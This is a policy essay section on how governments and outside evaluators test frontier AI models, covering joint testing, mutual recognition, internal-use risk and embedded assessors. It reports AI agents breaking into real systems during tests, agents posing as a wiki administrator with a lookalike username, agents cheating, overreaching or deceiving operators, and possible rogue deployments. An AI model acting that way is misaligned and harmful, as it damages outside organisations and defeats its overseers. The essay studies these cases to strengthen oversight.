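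In the first exercise, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. Small differences in how the institutes ran the tests affected the results. The next exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. A third, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

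These exercises are good preparation for joint testing before release, but they don't show that ten governments could do it. In the first two, the institutes used models that people could already download, so they didn't have to protect trade secrets or finish before a launch. They were also mostly studying their testing methods. A group that needs months to agree on how to translate a question would struggle to test a new model in 20 business days unless it had prepared the tests in advance.

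Classified tests restrict who can take part. The NSA might share its cyber benchmark with British intelligence, since the two countries have exchanged secrets for decades, but probably not with every member of the network. A joint exercise could therefore have an open part for everyone and a secret part for two or three close allies. The other members would see only a short conclusion from the secret part, and might reasonably give it less weight than tests they had run themselves.

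Export controls are a more serious obstacle, because they can end a joint test overnight. The June directive told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, which, read literally, includes most of UK AISI's staff. A contract between the institute and Anthropic wouldn't help, since the company would still have to obey American law. The Commerce Department could solve this by exempting named evaluators in allied countries before testing starts. There is some precedent, since in 2024 it removed many licence requirements for Britain and Australia to support AUKUS, their defence pact with the United States.

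### Accepting another country's results

A government could also accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. One 30-day window could then serve any number of countries. Developers would like this best because they would need to support only one set of testers.

Governments already share the work of checking the security of ordinary software and hardware. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems, though only some of them issue certificates. The arrangement covers mainly the lower levels of scrutiny, and a member may refuse to rely on a foreign certificate when a product will protect classified information.

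Aviation shows the risk of relying on another country's safety review. Other countries relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second of two fatal crashes, in March 2019, Chinese and European regulators grounded the aircraft before the Americans did. The European agency then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. A country that accepts foreign results therefore needs the staff and legal power to investigate for itself.

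Full recognition is probably premature for frontier models. The exercises on Llama showed that test results depend on small choices of method, and tests soon go out of date. Britain would also exchange its own tests for those of a much smaller American institute. The United States would arguably gain more by accepting British results, but that may not appeal to officials who want to go first because the companies are American.

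Secrecy makes it even harder for one government to accept another's test results. If the NSA reported only that a model fell below its classified threshold, British officials couldn't tell whether the threshold was low enough to protect a British hospital with old software. Export controls matter less if a country only reads reports, but they could still stop it from checking a result by testing the model itself.

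Partial recognition is more practical. UK AISI could accept CAISI's results on familiar unclassified benchmarks, after repeating a small sample, and spend its time on new attacks against the safeguards. CAISI could do the same with UK AISI's results. This would work best if both tested at the same time, since each could still ask the developer about the other's results before launch.

| Arrangement | Time for the US and UK | Time for the US and three others | Effect of secrecy | Effect of export controls |
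|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Home country first, then one at a time | 58 days | 114 days | The home country may keep its findings | Later testers may never get access |
| Joint testing | 30 days | 30 days | Some members can't join every test | Foreign testers can lose access midway |
| Mutual recognition | 30 days | 30 days | Others can't check secret results | Others may be unable to retest |

### Countries with no frontier developer

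Most countries have no company that trains frontier models and no legal or commercial leverage over one. They still face many of the same risks once a model is released, since an attacker can use it against a hospital in any country. Jones reports that an earlier Claude Mythos model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. Few of their countries could have built the model or insisted on testing it.

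Such a country can study what developers publish, as the Norwegian centre at Simula did when it compared the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This requires no permission and can reveal that a company has stopped reporting a test it used to run. But it can't reveal a weakness that the developer hasn't reported, and developers usually publish system cards on launch day, when it is too late to delay the release.

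Some countries can offer expertise in return for access. Kenya's researchers can test whether a safeguard that works in English fails in Swahili, and Singapore has led much of the network's work on languages. Developers sell worldwide, so they have good reason to want this help, but expertise gives a small country less leverage than a large market would. Britain has far more to offer, including what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and still lost access to at least one model.

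Countries can also pool their efforts. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most advanced models for all 27 EU members, so Estonia doesn't need to negotiate with OpenAI by itself. Countries outside the EU could lend staff to a larger institute, such as the American or British one, in exchange for its findings. That institute's government would have to allow it to share them, so the agreement would need to include this permission from the start.

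A small country may benefit more from an early warning than from taking part in the tests. Its officials could do little with a model's full results on 40 hacking challenges, but they could act on a notice that the model can break into a particular kind of hospital software and that a patch is available. The governments that test the model could send such notices to every country's cybersecurity agency before release without revealing their test methods or giving anyone access to the model.

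## Does testing just before release come too late?

A model can do harm while only its developer has it, and it can become more dangerous after evaluators have finished testing it. Joint tests and early warnings before release help less in these cases than when the danger begins at release. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies in autumn 2026.

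### Danger while the model is still private

Testing before sale suits a medical device, because a device that stays in the factory can't hurt a patient. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model is different, because possessing it or using it internally can put the public at risk. Someone who steals the weights can use them immediately, and a test in the month before launch does little to prevent the theft. The paper also warns that employees may misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons.

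A model may also act harmfully without anyone intending it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents there could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in METR's report in which agents cheated, overreached or deceived their operators, and argues that rules about testing public products miss the most significant risks. The count doesn't show how serious the incidents were, but all of these agents were working inside the companies.

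Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A 30-day window ending at the announcement would have opened at least 12 days after staff got the model. The June order allows the same gap because it sets no limit on internal use before its 30 days begin.

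In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said that outsiders finished their safety tests of GPT-5 after the model was broadly deployed inside the company. xAI said that outside tests of Grok 4 were finished before broad internal deployment, and the Chinese developer Z.ai said the same about tests of GLM-4.6 for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). The institute gives no timing for Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's answer is fairly believable because it is the least flattering of the three. xAI didn't name its evaluators, so its answer is hard to check. Even if outside tests finish before broad internal deployment, a small team could already have been using the model for months.

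### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic started checking the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests two days later and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a production database, one published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and one scanned about 9,000 targets.

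Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. It noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

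All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

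A release window wouldn't have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during the kind of test that evaluators run in that window. If more outsiders test unrestricted models without properly isolating them, there will probably be more accidents. The January case also shows that a window can close before anyone notices a break-in, since Anthropic had the transcript for about seven months before it found this one.

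However, the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary internal use, because the models had been told to attack something. They also don't show that the released versions, which have safeguards, would have done the same. And evaluators can sometimes detect this behaviour before release, as UK AISI did when it saw OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside a simulated exercise.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence that late testing misses problems. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its argument. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that agents reached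 the internet from inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to share notes on their tasks. From 26 May, some posed as its administrator by using a lookalike Cyrillic letter in the username. OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki for months before disclosing it. An evaluator who arrived a month before launch might have found the same tendencies in the model, but the agents would already have acted on them.

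### What changes after release

Users have far more time than evaluators to find out what a model can do, and a better prompt or a better program for running the model can make it more dangerous even if the developer changes nothing. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, and said that capability tests before deployment were "not a sufficient risk management strategy", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

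Developers also change their products by training a model further, letting it run for longer or connecting it to new tools. A chatbot that can describe a fraud poses a different risk once it can send emails and make payments. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests even if the customer doesn't intend that.

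Evaluators can't run a full testing window for every change. If a developer updates its model every four weeks and each update needs 20 business days of testing, the model is always being tested. But if only a new model name triggers testing, a developer can avoid it by calling a large change an update. The trigger for testing should therefore depend on what has changed. The window lengths below are suggestions.

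| Change | Outside testing |
|---|---|
| A new model, or enough further training to raise scores on dangerous tasks | A full window of 20 business days |
| New tools, permissions or much longer running times | About 10 business days with the tools connected |
| Weaker or redesigned safeguards | About 5 business days attacking the final version |
| A new fine-tuning service | About 5 business days of trying to remove the refusals |
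| A new elicitation method that raises an existing model's scores | A retest within 10 business days, while the model stays on sale |
| Bug fixes, lower prices or a different tone | A notice to the evaluators |

Charnock and colleagues similarly propose access levels that rise with the size of the change. Evaluators could use quick benchmarks to decide which row applies, as happens under the EU Code when a developer claims that a new model is similar to an older one.

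Each updated model should be compared with the last version that outsiders fully tested. Otherwise small gains can add up, as they could under the EU Code's exemption. For example, if a rise of five points on a hacking test triggers a new waiting period, but each update is compared only with the one before it, four updates of three points each would add 12 points without triggering one.

If someone finds a new elicitation method after a model is released, there is no launch left to delay. The developer can restrict a hosted model while evaluators retest it, but copies of open weights stay in use.

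### Open-weight models from developers outside any agreement

An evaluator that has no agreement with the developer can't test an open-weight model until it is public. METR lists three reports it produced in 2025 on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement. Its report on DeepSeek-R1 appeared on 5 March, about six weeks after DeepSeek published the model. By then anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have downloaded it.

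Testing can still be useful after a model's weights are published. Evaluators can then examine its activations, remove its refusals and train it further, without a contract or the developer's permission to publish their results. This is deeper access than they usually get to an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Evaluators can also tell hospitals and software maintainers what attackers now have. To publish the first results within days, they need tests, computing power and staff ready before the model appears.

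Tests of closed models can give defenders some warning of what open models may later be able to do. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it described the model as three to six months behind the leading frontier models, Transformer reported. If that gap holds, defenders who learn in January that the best closed model can break into a certain kind of network have until roughly April to July before a model with a similar ability is free to download. That is much longer than a 30-day window. But the estimate is DeepSeek's own, and an open model might catch up faster at hacking than at other tasks.

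Governments could also try to bring more of these developers into an agreement. Z.ai, which publishes its weights, told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside evaluators a helpful-only or base model with no limit on queries. It named only one of these evaluators, an academy under China's industry ministry that tests for "general safety issues". An American or European evaluator might get similar access if its own government allowed the contact.

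### Tests during training

An evaluator could test a model at several agreed points instead of only right before release. These might be the end of the long first phase of training, each large increase in later training, and the day before most of the company's staff get the model. The evaluator would test a saved copy of the model, so the developer could keep training.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, but it decides which ones and when. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposes a rule that if at least ten people at a laboratory can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. Suppose ten employees get a model on 1 March, the whole company gets it on 1 April and the public gets it on 1 June. Under this rule, METR would get access on 1 March, three months before release and a month before the rest of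 the company. With a 30-day window before release, it would get access on 2 May.

The same commenter recalls how hard it was, during an early evaluation at Anthropic, to keep the model running for METR while the company was rebuilding its systems. Early results also go out of date, so a reassuring result in March is weak evidence about the model in June. An alarming result is more useful, because the developer can add safeguards or limit internal access while there is still time.

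### Regular reviews of the developer

Some risks depend more on the company than on the model. Apollo points out that an evaluator who tests only the model can't tell whether the developer's monitoring covers every internal use or how staff respond to a warning. METR therefore designed its review of the four companies to be repeated periodically, independent of releases, and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

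The companies in that pilot couldn't veto METR's public report, but any of them could have left without the public knowing. They could also redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central, partly to keep good relations with the companies.

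Reviewers can also check a developer's own risk reports. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or an earlier model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, some of it newer, but thought the report itself didn't support it.

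A second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), came out in October under terms that let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic didn't redact anything. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the review's main finding was that the risk was low mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. That finding is a more useful warning than a low rating alone, since the models keep getting more capable.

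These reviews are slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but that the catastrophic risk was still low. In the 113 days between those dates, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

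### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor can follow a model through training and internal use, and see how the company monitors it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. 春夏冬 describes the terms. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they normally can't see the design of the models because METR also works with other developers. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

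Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on whether something belongs in one of them. METR can tell readers what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's work with other evaluators is at an earlier stage. They have fewer rights, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

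Redactions can remove a lot even under good terms. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since helping rivals build stronger models faster could itself increase the risk. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, though METR described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

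OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their scopes differ a lot.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
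| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably a second test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, unpaid, with no publication about internal-only models |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

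OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication, and its protocols provide for responsible disclosure periods. A delay gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But if the delay runs past the model's launch, the public gets the model before being warned about the weakness. 春夏冬's account of METR's terms with Anthropic mentions no such delay.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because those are the models that a release window doesn't cover. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's team will see at least one of them. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read it. But the public won't learn from Transluce about a dangerous model while OpenAI keeps that model private.

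Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The Apollo and Transluce pilots also have end dates, so they are more like long periods of sharing not tied to a launch than continuous access. Transluce says the pilot isn't comparable to employee-level access.

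Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that even the fuller arrangement depends on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR is also small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with employees of some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. A law that guaranteed access would end the dependence on Anthropic's permission, but not the social ties.

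Cotra (2026) raises a different worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Embedded assessors may therefore see a great deal and still disagree about what it means. The same problem applies just as much to a 30-day window, which gives evaluators less to look at.

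### Why keep a release window?

An evaluator working in a release window knows the date by which its findings can still affect the launch, whereas METR's slowest reviews arrived after later models had launched. The developer also has a clear choice between releasing the model, restricting it and waiting. When an embedded assessor reports outside such a window that the company's monitoring is weaker than expected, it is much less obvious who has to do what, and by when.

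Outsiders can also check whether a developer kept to a waiting period before release, because the release date is public, while the date a company's staff start using a model usually isn't. Release brings new dangers even if the model was safe inside the company, since millions of strangers can start attacking its safeguards. Those safeguards may not be final until the last weeks before release.

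METR does both kinds of work. It published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 the day the model launched in September 2026, and in October and November it published reviews of how Anthropic and OpenAI manage risk internally.

In the 20-day schedule described earlier, evaluators spend six days connecting the model and adapting their tests. Embedded assessors who have followed the model since training could do most of that beforehand and spend the time saved attacking the final safeguards. Government testers would still need their own access, because private assessors generally can't run classified tests.

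A developer could also give evaluators a second, shorter window to test the model before broad internal deployment. For example, they might get five business days before more than a hundred employees can use it. Only people inside the company could confirm that the developer had kept to this rule, so an embedded assessor would be well suited to checking it.
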